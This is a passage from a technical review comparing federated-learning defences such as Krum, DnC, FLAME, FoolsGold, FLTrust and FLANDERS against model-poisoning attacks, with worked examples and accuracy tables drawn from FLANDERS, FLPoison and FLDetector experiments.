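and the server removes those with the highest scores. Suppose 20 of 100 clients shift their updates by 3 in the same direction. The average moves by 0.6, which leaves the attackers 2.4 away from it and honest clients typically 0.6 away, so DnC removes the attackers. With 80 attackers the distances swap, and DnC removes the honest clients.

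### Comparing directions

FLAME, FoolsGold and FLTrust compare updates by the cosine of the angle between them, so sending a longer update doesn't help an attacker in the comparison. The descriptions below are based on work by Zhang and colleagues, who built the FLPoison benchmark.

*FLAME* clusters updates by the angle between them and keeps the main group. It then shortens any update longer than the median length and adds noise to the global model to weaken backdoors. It needs most clients to be honest.

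Unlike Krum, *FoolsGold* reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar. It assumes that many fake clients controlled by one attacker will send similar updates, while honest clients with different data will not. In principle this could work against a malicious majority that sends identical updates, although Zhang and colleagues list an honest majority among its requirements. It has no similar updates to detect when an attacker controls only one client, and it may mistake honest clients with similar data for one attacker's fake clients.

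*FLTrust* compares each client's update with g₀, an update that the server trains on its own small, clean dataset. Each update's weight is its cosine similarity to g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ before averaging. Suppose g₀ is (1, 0), an honest client sends (0.8, 0.6), and two attackers send (−50, 0) and (60, 80). The first attacker's update gets no weight. The server shortens the second attacker's update to (0.6, 0.8) and gives it a weight of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the honest client's, so it still has considerable influence.

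FLTrust has no fixed limit on the number of attackers because it doesn't rely on a majority. But many weakly aligned attackers can together have substantial weight. If 80 attackers each had a cosine of 0.1 and 20 honest clients each had 0.8, the attackers would supply a third of the total weight. The server also needs data similar to the clients', which *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* considers unrealistic because client data never leave the clients.

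The distinction between similarity and history is not always clear in these examples. FoolsGold compares updates accumulated over many rounds, and FLTrust compares clients with a trusted reference instead of each other. *Centred clipping*, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed alongside their proof about memory, limits how far each update can be from the previous round's aggregate. If that aggregate was 1.0 and the limit is 0.5, the malicious 1,000 in the five-client example counts as 1.5, and the average is 1.1. None of these three defences forecasts what an individual client will send.

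### Why a coordinated majority wins within a round

In the other five-client example, three attackers each sent 1.5 and two honest clients sent 0.9 and 1.1. If the server again counts two neighbours, each malicious update gets a Krum score of 0, the best possible, because the other two attackers sent the same value. The honest updates score 0.40 and 0.20, so Krum picks 1.5.

When half the clients are attackers, no rule that uses only the submitted values can reliably tell which half is honest. Suppose 50 of 100 clients send 1.0 and the other 50 send 1.5. Either group could be the honest one, and the server receives the same numbers in both cases. Any rule that uses only those numbers must therefore give the same answer in both, and that answer will be at least 0.25 away from the honest value in at least one case. When attackers outnumber honest clients, a rule that selects the larger group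 will select the attackers.

The argument assumes that attackers coordinate. If they send unrelated noise, their updates don't cluster together, so honest clients can form the largest cluster without being a majority.

### What forecasting assumes instead

FLANDERS also uses what each client sent before. Suppose all five clients were honest in the previous round and sent 1.0, and the server forecasts 1.0 for each of them again. The three attackers now have a squared error of 0.25 each, while the two honest clients have 0.01 each. With k = 2, the server keeps the honest clients and gets an average of 1.0, even though the attackers outnumber them.

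If the attackers had already sent 1.5 undetected in the previous round, their forecast errors would be 0 and the server would keep their updates instead. If one group has always sent 1.0 and another has always sent 1.5, the server can't tell from the history which group is honest unless there is some reason to believe that an earlier state was clean.

FLANDERS can withstand a malicious majority that forms after training has begun. It has no principled defence against one that is there from the start, because the robust rules that Gabrielli and colleagues recommend for round 1 need an honest majority. Their paper gives conflicting accounts of when the attack started, so it is unclear how well FLANDERS handles a malicious majority in practice.

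Cold-start clients have no earlier state for FLANDERS to compare with. It therefore loses most of what distinguishes it from similarity-based defences in a large federation where few clients return from one round to the next.

### Robust rules with and without the filter

Gabrielli and colleagues tested five robust aggregation rules alone and then with FLANDERS filtering the client models before aggregation. The table gives accuracy on MNIST, first without the filter and then with it.

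| Rule | Malicious share | Gaussian noise | LIE | OPT | Min-Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 20% | 81% → 81% | 57% → 86% | 61% → 58% | 63% → 85% |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 78% → 83% | 57% → 82% | 76% → 75% | 48% → 77% |
| Multi-Krum | 20% | 73% → 87% | 86% → 85% | 83% → 85% | 80% → 77% |
| Bulyan | 20% | 81% → 83% | 88% → 88% | 85% → 84% | 84% → 87% |
| DnC | 20% | 20% → 88% | 14% → 87% | 69% → 65% | 30% → 88% |
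| Median | 80% | 34% → 81% | 19% → 84% | 13% → 85% | 23% → 81% |
| Trimmed mean | 80% | 15% → 81% | 13% → 83% | 20% → 83% | 18% → 85% |
| Multi-Krum | 80% | 80% → 87% | 12% → 90% | 17% → 88% | 25% → 89% |
| Bulyan | 80% | Not applicable → 89% | Not applicable → 85% | Not applicable → 88% | Not applicable → 82% |
| DnC | 80% | 21% → 85% | 11% → 87% | 17% → 89% | 11% → 87% |

When 20% of clients were malicious, FedAvg with FLANDERS reached 86%, 83%, 62% and 85% under the four attacks, while Bulyan alone reached 81%, 88%, 85% and 84%. Chance can shift these results by five points or more, so only the gap under OPT (62% against 85%) is clearly meaningful. Across all four datasets, Bulyan alone did better in 13 of 16 comparisons. If fewer than a quarter of clients are expected to be malicious, these results give little reason to prefer forecasting, except that FLANDERS with FedAvg trained notably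 faster than Bulyan.

FLANDERS helped the median and trimmed mean against LIE and Min-Max, two attacks that shift parameters without making them stand out. It didn't help them against OPT, where it discarded more honest updates than a random filter would. On CIFAR-10, adding FLANDERS to the median under OPT lowered accuracy from 24% to 17%.

When 80 of 100 clients sent Gaussian noise, Multi-Krum alone reached 80% accuracy, while FedAvg with FLANDERS reached 75%. Krum's guarantee allows only 48 attackers, but Multi-Krum still worked because the noisy updates were far from each other as well as from the honest ones, so the 20 honest updates had the closest neighbours. Multi-Krum must have been configured for 80 attackers, since keeping more than 20 updates would have let noise into the average.

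The median also tolerates a noisy majority, up to a point. With 60 noisy clients, about 30 of their values fall on each side of the honest ones, so the middle value is still honest, and the median alone reached 84% accuracy. With 80 noisy clients, there are only 20 honest values. By my calculation, the noisy values then split unevenly enough to push the median outside the honest values for about 3% of parameters, or some 4,600 parameters of the MNIST network in every round. This could explain why accuracy fell to 34%.

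The FLANDERS filter helped most against the coordinated attacks LIE, OPT and Min-Max. With 80% malicious clients, no aggregation rule exceeded 25% accuracy on MNIST under these attacks without the filter, while every rule reached at least 81% with it. The rules' failure is unsurprising, since 80% is more than any of them is designed to tolerate. A more informative comparison would include FLTrust, which doesn't need an honest majority. Gabrielli and colleagues leave it out because it requires the server to collect data and act like a client. They also omit FoolsGold, which would be worth testing against attackers that send identical updates.

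### DnC probably had a poor setting

Without the filter, DnC's results are suspiciously close to plain FedAvg's. With 20% malicious clients, DnC reached 20%, 14%, 69% and 30% on MNIST, compared with FedAvg's 18%, 12%, 63% and 34%. DnC even failed against Gaussian noise, which should be easy for a method that looks for unusual variation.

According to the paper, setting c = 1 makes DnC keep only the update with the best score. But Zhang and colleagues describe c as a multiple of the number of attackers, so c = 1 should remove as many updates as there are attackers. Neither description fits the results. Under Gaussian noise, the single best update would almost certainly be honest, and removing 20 updates should eliminate nearly all the noise. Accuracy this close to FedAvg's suggests that DnC removed hardly any updates. Perhaps the code removed one update instead of keeping one, though only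 inspecting the code could confirm this.

The FLPoison benchmark supports the view that DnC can do much better. It covers 15 attacks and 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and both iid and non-iid data, for 2,040 settings in all. The table shows average accuracy under the benchmark's model-poisoning attacks. The MNIST figures average over the two training algorithms, and the CIFAR-10 figures also average over iid and non-iid data.

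| Defence | MNIST, iid | MNIST, non-iid | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 73% | 52% | 57% |
| Trimmed mean | 74% | 44% | 62% |
| Median | 89% | 56% | 69% |
| Krum | 71% | 46% | 60% |
| Multi-Krum | 68% | 47% | 65% |
| Bulyan | 68% | 45% | 63% |
| Centred clipping | 79% | 55% | 62% |
| DnC | 96% | 70% | 70% |
| FLAME | 90% | 63% | 67% |
| FoolsGold | 79% | 61% | Failed to run |
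| FLTrust | 94% | 90% | 72% |

DnC was among the best defences and performed far better than plain averaging on MNIST. Its near-failure in the FLANDERS experiments is therefore weak evidence against it.

Bulyan, by contrast, was the strongest rule in the FLANDERS tests with 20% malicious clients, but on MNIST in FLPoison it did worse than no defence. FLPoison includes attacks that Gabrielli and colleagues did not use, such as reversing the direction of the honest clients' average update. Zhang and colleagues found this attack particularly effective against Krum, on which Bulyan relies. The ranking of defences depends a lot on the attacks and settings used.

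The attacks also behave differently in the two sets of experiments. In FLPoison, LIE lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged across defences, only from 71% to 70%. In the FLANDERS tests, it reduced FedAvg to random guessing on the same dataset with 20% malicious clients. Zhang and colleagues say that LIE's standard formula made the attack too weak on CIFAR-10 and that the attack needs manual tuning. They found Gaussian noise, reversed gradients and OPT the most damaging overall, so simple attacks are still useful for testing defences, even if they don't test a forecaster very hard.

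All the defences did better with iid data, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost none is robust when the data is non-iid. FLTrust was the main exception, probably because its reference does not depend on how much honest clients disagree. In a separate MNIST test, raising the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48% lowered average accuracy by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with DnC and FLTrust.

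FLPoison does not test settings where most clients are malicious, or any detector that forecasts individual clients' updates. Its results can correct assessments of competing defences, but they can't show how FLANDERS ranks among them.

### A direct comparison using FLDetector

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* tests FLDetector alongside FLAME and FLTrust, with 30% of clients malicious and all clients taking part in every round. The table gives the share of clients that each detector classified correctly. The untargeted attack is a version of OPT aimed at the trimmed mean, and the average also includes four attacks that involve backdoors.

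| Detector | Untargeted attack, range across five datasets | Average over five attacks and five datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLDetector | 79% to 99% | 86% |
| FLAME | 77% to 79% | 84% |
| FLTrust | 81% to 87% | 81% |
| Flagging nobody | 70% | 70% |

Forecasting did clearly better against the untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, MNIST and FEMNIST, where FLDetector classified at least 93% of clients correctly. On the other two datasets, FLTrust was slightly ahead. Averaged over all five attacks, the three detectors had similar accuracy, and none was far above the 70% that a server would get by flagging nobody. Flagging nobody would also avoid the false alarms that all three raised when there was no attack.

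A forecaster can outperform similarity checks even when attackers are a minority, but the advantage depends on the attack and dataset. The result doesn't transfer directly to FLANDERS, which uses a different forecast and drops a fixed number of updates.

### Choosing and combining defences

The table compares the main options. Cost refers to the server's computation in each round.

| Defence | Main assumption | Data needed | Cost | Catches | Misses |
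| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median, trimmed mean | Honest majority | Current updates | Low, roughly proportional to m × d | Extreme values | Small coordinated shifts, coordinated majorities |
| Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan | Honest majority, or about three quarters for Bulyan; b known | Current updates | Moderate, grows with m² × d | Isolated updates, including a noisy majority for Multi-Krum | Coordinated majorities |
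| DnC | Honest majority; b known | Current updates | Grows with the cube of the sampled parameters | A shared push in one direction | Coordinated majorities; weaker on non-iid data |
| FLAME | Honest majority | Current updates | Moderate, grows with m² × d | Unusual directions, many backdoors | Coordinated majorities |
| FoolsGold | Attackers resemble each other more than honest clients do | Accumulated updates | Grows with m² | Groups of near-copies | Lone or varied attackers |
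| FLTrust | Server's data resemble clients' data | Small clean dataset | Low, plus training on the server | Updates that point away from the server's | Harmful updates in a similar direction |
| FLANDERS | Clean early history, returning clients, suitable k | Each client's recent updates | Grows with the cubes of m and the sampled parameters | Coordinated majorities in the published tests | OPT with a malicious minority, imitated forecasts |

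With 100 clients and the MNIST network, Krum needs roughly a billion operations to compare every pair of updates. FLANDERS needs on the order of 10 billion for its 100 fitting steps, even though it samples only 500 parameters. Both are manageable for a server. In FLPoison, Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and Bulyan took about 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, while DnC took 735 times as long and FoolsGold 1,634 times.

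Combining FLANDERS with a similarity-based rule helps most when they miss different attacks. With 20% of clients running the OPT attack, filtering with FLANDERS before FedAvg gave only 62% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 85% before Multi-Krum and 84% before Bulyan. Multi-Krum and Bulyan did just as well without FLANDERS, so they were compensating for its weakness against this attack. When most clients are coordinated attackers, FLANDERS helps the similarity-based rule by removing enough of them for the rule to work again.

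However, the server has to adjust the rule after filtering so that it allows only for the attackers that the filter is likely to have missed. If FLANDERS has already removed 20 of 100 updates and Bulyan still allows for 20 attackers, Bulyan would select 40 of the remaining 80 updates and have no values left to average. With the same setting, Multi-Krum would discard another 20 updates, all of them honest if the filter had worked perfectly.

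Combining forecasting with a similarity check can also weaken the defence. When attackers imitated the forecast on the sampled parameters, Multi-Krum did worse with FLANDERS filtering first than alone, because FLANDERS had discarded honest updates that Multi-Krum needed. A server could reduce this risk by letting the similarity check restore some flagged updates, but if most clients were coordinated attackers, the check would restore malicious updates.

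The most promising combination may be FLTrust for the first few rounds and FLANDERS afterwards. FLTrust's small trusted dataset could provide the clean start that FLANDERS needs without requiring an honest majority, and the server would not have to rely on that dataset for the rest of training. Nobody has tested this in the work discussed here, and a server that already has suitable data might do just as well using FLTrust throughout.
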